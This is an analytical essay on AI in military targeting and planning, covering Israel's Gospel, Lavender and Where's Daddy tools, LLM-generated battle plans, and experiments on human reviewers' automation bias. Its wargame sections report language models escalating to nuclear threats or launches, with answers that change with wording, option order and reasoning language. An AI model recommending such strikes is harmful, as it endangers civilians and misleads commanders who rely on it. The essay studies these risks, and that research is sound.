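Someone who thinks wrongly killing a person is nine times as bad as failing to strike a fighter should require at least a 90 per cent chance that the target is a fighter. A 50 per cent cut-off treats the two errors as equally bad. Any cut-off that leads straight to a strike implies such a ratio, even if nobody writes it down. This calculation leaves out bystanders, and a favourable result would not make a strike lawful. A score of 80 out of 100 also need not mean an 80 per cent chance that the person is a fighter.

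A low threshold is reasonable if a flag only starts an investigation, since a mistake then wastes some hours of an analyst's time. Suppose analysts gather separate evidence on each person, clear 80 per cent of the wrongly flagged civilians and mistakenly drop 10 per cent of the fighters. The strict list then leaves 16,200 fighters and 1,960 civilians, so 11 per cent of the remaining names are wrong. With the looser list, 26 per cent of the remaining names are wrong, and analysts must investigate 48,400 people instead of 27,800. Experiments are needed to establish whether busy reviewers catch close to 80 per cent of the wrongly flagged civilians.

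The threshold can also fall without anyone deciding to lower it. If a headquarters wants 100 new names a day, it takes the 100 highest scores, and the next day it takes the 100 below those. Shanahan observed that planned target lists run down after about two weeks, which suggests that the pressure for new names would begin around then. Whoever sets the cut-off or the daily quota decides how thousands of people will be treated before any officer opens a file, and a commander who approves the files one by one may never learn what the cut-off or quota was.

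### The Gospel and the supply of buildings

Israel's military had been trying for years to produce targets faster. Aviv Kochavi, then its chief of staff, created a division for the purpose in 2019 and said in December 2022 that the army now identified "as many targets in a month as it did in a year".

One of the tools was the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli armed forces (IDF, 2024) say the system combines separate data sets and suggests objects that may be linked to an armed group. They say an analyst must examine the basis of each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. Human Rights Watch, drawing on press reports, says the Gospel proposed military sites, tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Intelligence analysts told journalists that the power targets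 were civilian structures, which the military struck to shock the population into pressuring Hamas.

In late 2023, sources told the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that staff went through the Gospel's output with a checklist and had no time to study a target in depth. One said, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The military denies that quantity displaced judgment, but its own figures support the claim of high volume. It announced striking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or almost 430 a day. By mid-December the total had passed 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). An Israeli colonel told The Jerusalem Post early in the war that, for the first time, the army could assemble new targets faster than it attacked them.

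The military's statements about the Gospel seem inconsistent. Northeast Herald quotes one that describes automatic tools used "to produce targets at a fast pace", with the aim of a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. In a later official account, the military says the tools do not "select or generate targets on their own". Both statements may be true if an analyst examines every suggestion. But a complete match would not show that this happens, because it could result either from an excellent machine or from analysts who had stopped checking it.

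The demand for targets in Gaza came from people. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, recounts a cabinet exchange reported by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. Halevi replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu said that he did not care about targets. Ben Daniel argues that AI closed this gap and made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate lawful decisions. A defender of the organisational view would point out that the pressure existed before AI was used to meet it. Both readings fit the exchange. Halevi's reply suggests that the approval process was limiting the number of strikes, and a tool that feeds targets into such a process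 faster weakens that limit even if nobody changes a rule.

### Lavender and the 37,000 names

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) describes a system of the same name that gave most of Gaza's 2.3 million people a score from 1 to 100. Abraham relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI that generated targets. They alleged that in the war's first weeks the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, including junior ones, and that the army relied on it almost completely. Before the war, they said, staff had verified by hand that a proposed human target was a senior operative, cross-checked the address and established when the person was home.

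According to the sources Nadibaidze and colleagues summarise, intelligence staff examined samples of Lavender's list for two weeks. Staff stopped checking when the samples showed 90 per cent accuracy, and officers could then adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer described the 20-second reviews that Human Rights Watch later cited, which were meant to confirm that the person was male. Such a check might catch a woman flagged because of her husband's phone but would miss a male paramedic.

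If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who should not have been on it. The Lieber Institute likewise writes that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified. The 10 per cent figure is somewhat suspect because it would require a very accurate model. In the invented territory, a model that caught 90 per cent of fighters would have to flag fewer than one civilian in 490 to keep wrong flags down to a tenth of the total. That is about a fifth of the strict version's rate. Lavender may have been that accurate, or fighters may have been a larger share of the people it scored. But the checkers could compare names only with the military's own files. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the account, repeats the claim that the training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition of an operative, they would have counted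 a flagged civil defence worker as correctly identified.

A rate measured in the first two weeks is also a poor guide to the third month, by which time families had moved and phones had changed hands. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

The IDF calls Lavender a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. It says the database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that a person's inclusion can never be the sole basis for identifying them as a target. It rejects claims that its tools select targets autonomously and that it uses them to strike unlawfully, calling both claims "completely false". It kept this position when it updated its statement in October 2026. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports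 that two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, call the use of such tools "a very preliminary" part of the process.

Much of the conflict arises because the IDF describes a procedure, while the sources describe how officers worked during a few weeks of very heavy bombing. An officer could satisfy a ban on relying solely on the system by glancing at one other item, so the written rule and the 20-second reviews could both be real. The IDF's word "database" is harder to accept, because the Unit 8200 presentation described software that rates people to find suspects nobody had listed, which is more than cross-referencing. Human Rights Watch believes this software was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology, but the military has not confirmed that inference.

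### Where's Daddy and the permitted deaths

Where's Daddy tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts operators when one enters a particular place, often the family home. It does not score people or choose targets. Outsiders have corroborated its existence better than that of the other two tools, although there is no official explanation of it. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm further technical details. In February 2023, a colonel who led Unit 8200's AI centre also described a system that locates dangerous people from a list, and said it cut hundreds of hours of work to seconds.

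Abraham's sources alleged that the army preferred to bomb marked men at home, usually at night with their families present, because they were easier to find there. If so, using the home as the trigger affected who died as much as any score did. With the same target list, an alert tied to a weapons store would have led to different people being killed. The method also fails if the man leaves between the alert and the bombing, or if someone else has the phone. *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, concludes that in many cases the target was not there. The film adds witnesses, but some of their testimony had already appeared in the earlier articles, so it is only partly independent support.

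The most serious allegation from Abraham's sources is that the army itself decided in the first weeks that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior operative whom Lavender marked. They also say that on several occasions it authorised killing more than 100 civilians to kill a battalion or brigade commander. The IDF replies that its procedures require a separate assessment of expected harm for each strike and do not permit strikes by category.

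If a tenth of the identifications were wrong in 1,000 strikes on junior operatives, 100 of the intended targets would be the wrong people. The alleged limit would allow up to 15,000 or 20,000 bystander deaths in the same strikes. That is a maximum, not an average, but most of those deaths would still have been permitted if Lavender had made no errors. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made a related point to The National (2024), saying that if things are going wrong, it is because people have the wrong rules, not because the machines are malfunctioning.

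Omand is right about who wrote the rules, but a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior operative does much less harm if the army can identify only a few hundred of them. With tens of thousands of names, the same limit can permit strikes across much of a city. The permissive rule and the long list each made the other more dangerous, so neither the advisory view nor blaming the software alone explains what the sources described.

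Some outside evidence suggests that the rule was looser. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) cites a December 2024 New York Times investigation whose headline was that Israel had loosened its rules for bombing Hamas fighters. An expert quoted in a Washington Post report, carried by the NZ Herald, also thought the military had lowered its threshold for acceptable civilian casualties. The IDF told the Post that, if anything, the tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate.

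### What outsiders can confirm

The scale of destruction in Gaza is much better established than the software's part in it. Ben Daniel cites a UN satellite analysis that found about 193,000 buildings, some 78 per cent of all structures in Gaza, had been damaged or destroyed by July 2025. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. Israeli military officials had long disputed the ministry's figures, but in January they reportedly accepted a total of around 70,000. None of these figures shows how many of the strikes began with a machine's suggestion.

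Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used each tool, or how far officers combined it with other intelligence. It sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer by September. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operation Swords of Iron*, an article in a military journal, credits the tools with transforming the tempo and precision of the campaign. The target counts support the claim about tempo, but testing the claim about precision would take a record of who the military meant to kill in each strike and who died.

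The interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis finding Lavender in breach of the law of war. Any such finding depends partly on which account of the officers' work is true. An inquiry could test the accounts against a few hundred strike files from October and November 2023, if each file showed the person's score, the cut-off in force that day, the other intelligence the analyst opened and how long the file was open on screen.

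## Wargames and plans written by language models

When commanders choose a plan, they settle much of what their force will attack, often before anyone has assessed a particular building or person as a target. A plan to cross a river, for example, makes the forces guarding the bridges likely targets. Language models can now draft such plans, test them in simulation and play the enemy in practice crises. If staffs rely on these models, a model's mistake could influence the fighting at an earlier stage than a mistake in a target list would.

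In a wargame, people play opposing sides in an invented conflict. Each side is given a situation and some forces, then chooses its moves. An umpire or a rulebook determines the result, which becomes the starting point for the next turn. After the game, the players discuss why they acted as they did. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) describes how such exercises have long been used to explore complicated situations, test responses to new threats and practise deciding under uncertainty.

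AI can play a side in a wargame, so organizers don't have to find experts to act as the enemy. It can run the same plan through a simulation thousands of times. It can also draft or score plans, which is the closest of these jobs to advising a commander. Some designers also let a language model judge the results, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes improving this judging by adopting the practices of traditional wargame umpires.

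Repeated simulation can make a forecast look firmer than it is. Suppose a plan to capture a bridge succeeds in 80 of 100 simulated runs. The margin of error from chance is about 8 percentage points, and 10,000 runs would cut it to less than 1. But if the simulated enemy never counterattacks when a real one would, all 10,000 runs contain that mistake.

### One plan, from mission to approval

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a complete planning loop built at the US Army Research Laboratory. The loop used versions of GPT-4, which is long out of date, but its steps are still a good guide to how newer designs work.

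In the scenario, a task force of 16 units must cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. The scenario runs in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game whose units the Army had modified to behave like tanks, infantry and aircraft.

The program first gives the model standing instructions, which tell it to act as a commander's assistant, supply extracts from military doctrine on subjects such as flank attacks, and list the only two orders it may use. One sends a unit to a point on the map and has it fight any enemy it meets on the way. The other sends a unit to attack a particular enemy unit. Staff then enter the mission, the positions of the bridges, and the type and location of every unit on both sides.

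Within seconds the model returns several plans. Each has a name, a short explanation of the strategy and an order for every friendly unit. The software draws the orders as arrows on a map. Staff pick a plan and ask for changes in ordinary language. For the experiment, Goecks and Waytowich chose two requests in advance. The first was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to send the scout alone to one bridge and split the other ground units between the enemy's two artillery units.

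Once a person approves the plan, the simulator plays it out. The plan earns 10 points for each unit that advances over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It loses 10 for each friendly unit lost and 10 for each retreat back across a bridge.

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the program and simulated each plan ten times. The best version, which included human changes, scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert who had played the scenario 15 times. It scored higher than the earlier AI methods but lost more friendly units. The expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most.

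The expert had the advantage of redirecting units throughout the battle, while the model gave each unit one order at the start. But the model benefited from an enemy that held fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol, and so never did anything that would upset a plan made in advance.

The scoring rule is harder to defend, because it can reward heavy losses and ignores harm to civilians. A unit that crosses a bridge, destroys one enemy unit and is then lost earns a net 10 points. If ten of the 16 units did the same, the plan would gain 100 points, though most commanders would regard those losses as a disaster. As with software that allocates aircraft, a commander who relied on the scores would be adopting these priorities.

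The plan also contains target choices, because an order to attack a particular enemy unit names a target. Someone who approves the plan may be approving as many as 16 such choices at once. That raises few legal questions in a game where every red unit is a combat unit. In a real city, the staff would still have to develop and validate each target, but the plan would largely determine which ones they worked on.

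Newer designs use the model earlier in planning. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a language model reads the written order from a higher headquarters and extracts the unit's objective and its stated and implied tasks. The paper calls for more precision here than at any other stage, because a misreading makes flawed plans much more likely. If the order is to keep a bridge open for refugees but the model reads it as an order to capture the bridge, it might offer three different plans of assault. Comparing them carefully would show the commander which plan was best, but not that all three rested on the same misreading.

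*IFPV* (2026) adds explicit limits on space, resources and coordination, then tests each plan in a detailed simulation and feeds the measurements back. These checks can catch a plan that needs more fuel than the unit has, but they would catch a misread order only if the scoring rule reflected what the higher commander wanted.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has tested software on parts of this work in two-week experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Developers work beside military crews and write small programs for particular steps in managing an air battle. The most useful figures come from the second and third trials, both held in 2025, and are reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, in an official account by the U.S. Department of War, and in Henley's *Human-machine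 teaming in battle management*.

| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match an aircraft and weapon to a target | Plan a sequence of actions, such as a long-range strike or moving aircraft to another base |
| Human crews | About 16 minutes for 3 options | About 19 minutes |
| Software | About 8 seconds for 10 options | Under a minute |
| Usable options, human crews | Officials called the two sides' accuracy similar | 48 per cent |
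| Usable options, software | 70 per cent in one case | 97 per cent for the best tool |

In the one DASH 2 case with a published rate, 30 per cent of the recommendations were unusable. The Department of War says that a single change to the algorithm would have raised the valid share above 90 per cent. A Space Force general on the project told The War Zone that in one type of error, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. An experienced planner would probably notice this at once if the weather was on the screen.

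The software also produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 30 per cent of those were invalid, each problem would have about 90 bad options. Reviewing all 300 at ten seconds each would take a person 50 minutes, about three times as long as a human crew took to write three plans. In practice, the software would have to rank or filter the options, and a commander would see only the top few.

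The professional crews' score of 48 per cent in DASH 3 was surprisingly low, which makes the machine's win less clear than it looks. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explained much of the low score in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave crews problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy vessel, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the trial was unclassified, the crews also had to work with approximations of the networks and weapons data they knew.

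Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents. Unlike the software, people forgot details under pressure. The company behind the 97 per cent result had also put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. A headquarters at war may not have anyone to tidy its scattered spreadsheets.

The 97 per cent figure is also for the best of several tools. An armed force that bought one of the others could get much worse plans, and the Air Force gave no comparable figure for those tools.

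DASH 3 also does not show that developers had fixed the cloud problem from DASH 2. Henley explains that the simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced some of its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output from a model. But a program can have every number right and still choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day because it left out the weather.

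These trials are reasonable evidence for using such software to write first drafts. People at war often face unfamiliar problems, and a program that can supply every missile's range would help them. The trials do not justify relying on the drafts unchecked. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

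The 2026 reports cover speed more than errors. After a larger trial in May, Ohlund said that early trends showed much faster decisions, though his team was still analysing the data, according to Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*. In the July trial, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports the organisers' view that the two services face the same decision problems and that well-designed software can free some of an operator's attention. Teams in that trial built tools to automate "target action recommendations" as well as courses of action, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, so the experiment included both targeting and planning.

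### Thunderforge and planning a whole campaign

While DASH deals with decisions that take minutes, Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is meant for the headquarters that plan whole campaigns. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that Scale AI won the prototype contract in March 2025, with Anduril supplying its Lattice software and Microsoft supplying a language model. US Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to receive it first.

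The design combines all three uses of AI in wargaming: language models, AI-driven simulations and "interactive agent-based wargaming", in which software agents play the participants (Defense One, 2025). Commanders would use the system to develop campaigns, assess strategy and allocate resources across a region.

Mistakes at this level would be harder to recognise than the mistake of using an infrared weapon in cloud. If the software recommends defending one island and leaving another, there may be no correct answer to compare it with, even after the war. The recommendation would also affect thousands of later decisions about where to send drones, which enemy bases to study and where to store munitions. Those decisions would determine which targets the force could find and reach.

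Campaign plans also depend on how an adversary will respond to pressure. A model that overestimates how often threats work could make a dangerous plan look safe.

### Language models in simulated crises

In early 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models act as the military and foreign policy leaders of invented nations, while another model described the consequences of their actions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the results for five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In scenarios that included a cyberattack and an invasion, all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation. Violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models took some.

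The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the game had no nuclear options, and the study found that models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' answers changed with the scenario. The study is especially useful because it includes a human comparison, which most later work has lacked. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are poor evidence about current software.

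#### Twenty-one nuclear games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of two invented nuclear powers, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

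At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), and strategic nuclear threats appeared in 76 per cent. The models never chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the wargames. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

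GPT-5.2 played very differently under a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a time limit and in every game with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. The model would have seemed cautious if tested only without a time limit. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different stories, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

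The rules are the strongest reason for doubt. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Games could also end in surrender, in mutual destruction or at a turn limit, but not in a negotiated settlement. A player who made a concession would normally lose territory and get nothing in return. The absence of concessions may therefore be mainly a response to the rules.

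The instructions also encouraged escalation. They described one leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might never come again. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently from one another with the same profiles and scenarios, so the wording cannot have determined everything. That is a good argument that the models differ, but it does not show how often any of them would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government, which could also telephone the other side, consult allies or wait.

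#### The same question asked five times

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, used a much larger and simpler test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on nuclear escalation and the rest on building, limiting or preventing nuclear weapons. Varying the countries and wording turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

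In the escalation scenarios, each model had to choose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, but they chose nuclear threats 8 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

The answers often changed when researchers asked again with the options in a different order.

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
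|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 per cent of prompts | 13 per cent |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 per cent | 17 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 47 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Qwen3 | 37 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36 per cent | 20 per cent |
| GLM-4.7 | 31 per cent | 34 per cent |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 per cent | 42 per cent |
| All models | 43 per cent | 24 per cent |

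A staff officer who asks a model once sees one recommendation with a fluent explanation. On about a quarter of these prompts, asking four more times would have produced both nuclear and non-nuclear advice. Software designers could make the advice more consistent by turning down the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers, but the model could then repeat a bad answer every time. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

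Models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be sensible, since states have different nuclear doctrines. The developer's nationality was a poor predictor of how often a model chose nuclear options. GLM and DeepSeek, both Chinese, chose them most often, while ERNIE, also Chinese, chose them least.

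The test has no human baseline, and experts also disagree about crises. Five colonels might disagree as often as five runs of GPT-5.2. Jensen and colleagues say that their multiple-choice format does not approximate real use, and they want experts to answer the same scenarios.

#### How the game changes the answer

Nuclear use in 95 per cent of games sounds impossible to reconcile with nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of answers. Part of the gap comes from counting. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or some 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

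1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 per cent

That is still only about half of what Payne observed. The rest must come from differences such as the rules, the scenarios and how each crisis built up over several turns.

A third experiment shows how strongly a game's design can influence a model's recommendation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a country with nuclear weapons facing one without them. The program scripted nine rounds of rising tension and left the final move to the model. It told the model that its side's leaders expected to win, that a launch would win immediately and that the enemy could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians. Each model answered 30 times in each of four languages, in situations where its side was losing, level or comfortably ahead.

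Five of the models launched in most runs in every condition. GPT-5.2 did so 93 to 100 per cent of the time, even when it was about to win anyway. Yet it almost never chose nuclear use in the multiple-choice test and rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in Payne's open-ended games. Its behaviour varies too much between tests for anyone to sensibly give a defence ministry a single number for how aggressive it is.

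Claude Sonnet 4.6, when comfortably ahead, launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Touchent then added an instruction to do all reasoning in English, and the English launch rate rose to 93 per cent. When the instruction was to reason in Japanese instead, the launch rate with the same English prompt was 37 per cent. A software engineer might add such an instruction for convenience, without suspecting that it could affect the advice.

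The launch rates reveal little about real crises, because Touchent made launching the winning move in a board game, and people also destroy their opponents in board games without a moral struggle. Touchent chose the game format partly because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. The format less easily explains the effect of language, because the rules stayed the same when the language changed.

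*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found a similar sensitivity in a scenario without a nuclear war, using 3,604 simulated games in which the United States pressured Denmark over Greenland. Models cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the English baseline, but coercive wording increased escalation in all eight. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) cautions that such agents reflect their training and instructions, so their behaviour does not directly show how states behave.

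Newer models have overtaken the ones in these experiments, and some of the rates have probably changed. The results support testing the whole system that a headquarters will use, with its own instructions, documents and tools, as Jensen and colleagues recommend. A test of the underlying model alone could miss the effect of the most important sentence in the instructions. The influence of these instructions lends some support to the organisational view, because the armed force and its contractors write them.

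On present evidence, a commander should not rely on a single answer from a language model about escalation. Asking the question several times in different words would be more useful, mainly because disagreement among the answers would show the staff where to think harder.

### Whether a draft steers the commander

A commander can reject a machine's plan and still be influenced by it. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, was sceptical at first but came to see the software's plans as "a solid starting point to build from", and described some as 80 per cent solutions. Finishing a draft saves time, but it also encourages a staff to repair it and spend less time looking for a different plan. Wood and colleagues warn that the way a decision support system frames a choice may undermine careful judgement.

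In a small check, Jensen and colleagues gave the models a sample of the scenarios again with "None of the above" as an extra option. In the arms control scenarios, which had originally offered only cooperation or refusal, models chose the new option in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. A commander choosing among three plans from a machine may be similarly limited by the options offered, but the missing option could be one that nobody in the room has thought of.

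It is still unclear whether this changes real decisions. The published DASH figures measure how fast people and machines produced plans and how many were valid, but not whether officers who started from a draft ended up with a different plan than they would have written alone. Jensen and colleagues call for research on whether models' tendencies alter the decisions people make.

In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could give several groups of officers the same crisis, with draft plans from a cautious model, draft plans from an aggressive one, or no drafts, and then compare the final plans. If the groups with aggressive drafts regularly chose to strike air bases while the others chose to move their own aircraft out of range, the software would have made those bases more likely to become targets without nominating any.

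## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

Requiring a person to approve every target adds judgement only if that person treats good and bad recommendations differently. Reviewers can fail to do this through automation bias, which means relying on software more than its accuracy warrants, or through algorithm aversion, which means relying on it less than its accuracy warrants. Suppose the software labels a school as a barracks. A reviewer with automation bias approves the strike even though the photograph shows a playground. If the software instead warns correctly that the building is a school, a reviewer with algorithm aversion may dismiss the warning because they remember the place as a barracks. Either failure could kill children, so distrusting the software is not always safer.

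In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe two forms of automation bias. In errors of commission, people follow a wrong recommendation. In errors of omission, they fail to act because the system did not prompt them, for example when nobody notices that a hospital is missing from the map.

### What pushes reviewers one way or the other

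Time pressure tends to favour acceptance, since checking a target takes minutes and approving it takes a click. The interface can also encourage agreement by showing the software's answer first, or make agreeing less work by requiring a written reason only for rejections. Dobos and colleagues describe a further motive, "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly because it spreads the blame if things go badly.

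Training and the confidence a system displays can lead people to trust it too much or too little. A warning that the software makes mistakes may lead people to check its output or to ignore it altogether. A label such as "extensively tested" encourages trust whether or not the system is reliable.

Accuracy can also make reviewers less alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a research review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. More accurate software would usually still be worth having. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch only two, eight errors remain, compared with 50 if 100 are wrong and reviewers catch half. But human review would contribute less to preventing errors.

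### The Vincennes and the Patriot

Kahn and colleagues treat the 1988 USS *Vincennes* disaster as a case of algorithm aversion. They say the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. In Crootof's account, the system showed the airliner with a fighter's icon, which looks more like automation bias. The accounts conflict over what the system got right, but in both the crew had correct information and fired anyway. A crew can trust one part of a combat system's display too much while ignoring another.

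In 2003, the Patriot air defence system was involved in two friendly-fire accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Established practice made matters worse because it favoured the automated settings. People could have intervened, but their organisation had taught them to let the system proceed.

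More human intervention might have saved the aircraft that the Patriots hit, but if Kahn and colleagues are right, human intervention was the problem on the *Vincennes*.

### What the experiments found

#### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They played five practice rounds, then ten more with some of the aircraft's features hidden. Each of these ten rounds had a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of them, participants gave an answer, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change it. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was right.

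People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. If so, a short introductory course could make some officers more prone to automation bias. The fall among people with the most background is the weakest part of the result, though, because few participants had that much and the statistical model assumed a simple curve. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the background index, which runs from 0 to 1.

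Other factors had modest effects. Harder rounds raised switching after AI advice by 3.5 percentage points, and the "extensively tested" description raised it by 1.7 points. The harder rounds had less time and more hidden features, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of time pressure.

Someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the aid well. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to welcome advice.

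#### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjustments for practice scores, AI background and other differences. The margins of error do not overlap. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the public in 9.0 per cent.

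The cadet result is encouraging, but it rests on only 20 mistakes, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove military training was the cause. The cadets also attended a selective academy, took the test three years after the public did, and received a little course credit for it.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of these rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. The true rate is probably much lower. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round used AI advice, so about 524 rounds would have included it. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, even though the paper describes a test of contradictory advice. If so, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would count as rejecting correct advice.

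Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. Trusting the description was reasonable, but the researchers had randomised the advice, so the "tested" adviser was wrong about as often as the untested one. An officer at a headquarters who sees a similar description cannot easily tell whether it reflects the system's reliability.

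#### A replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports the experiments that most closely imitate the real job. Across two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel worked with a replica of the interface and functions of a decision support system used in military targeting. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation.

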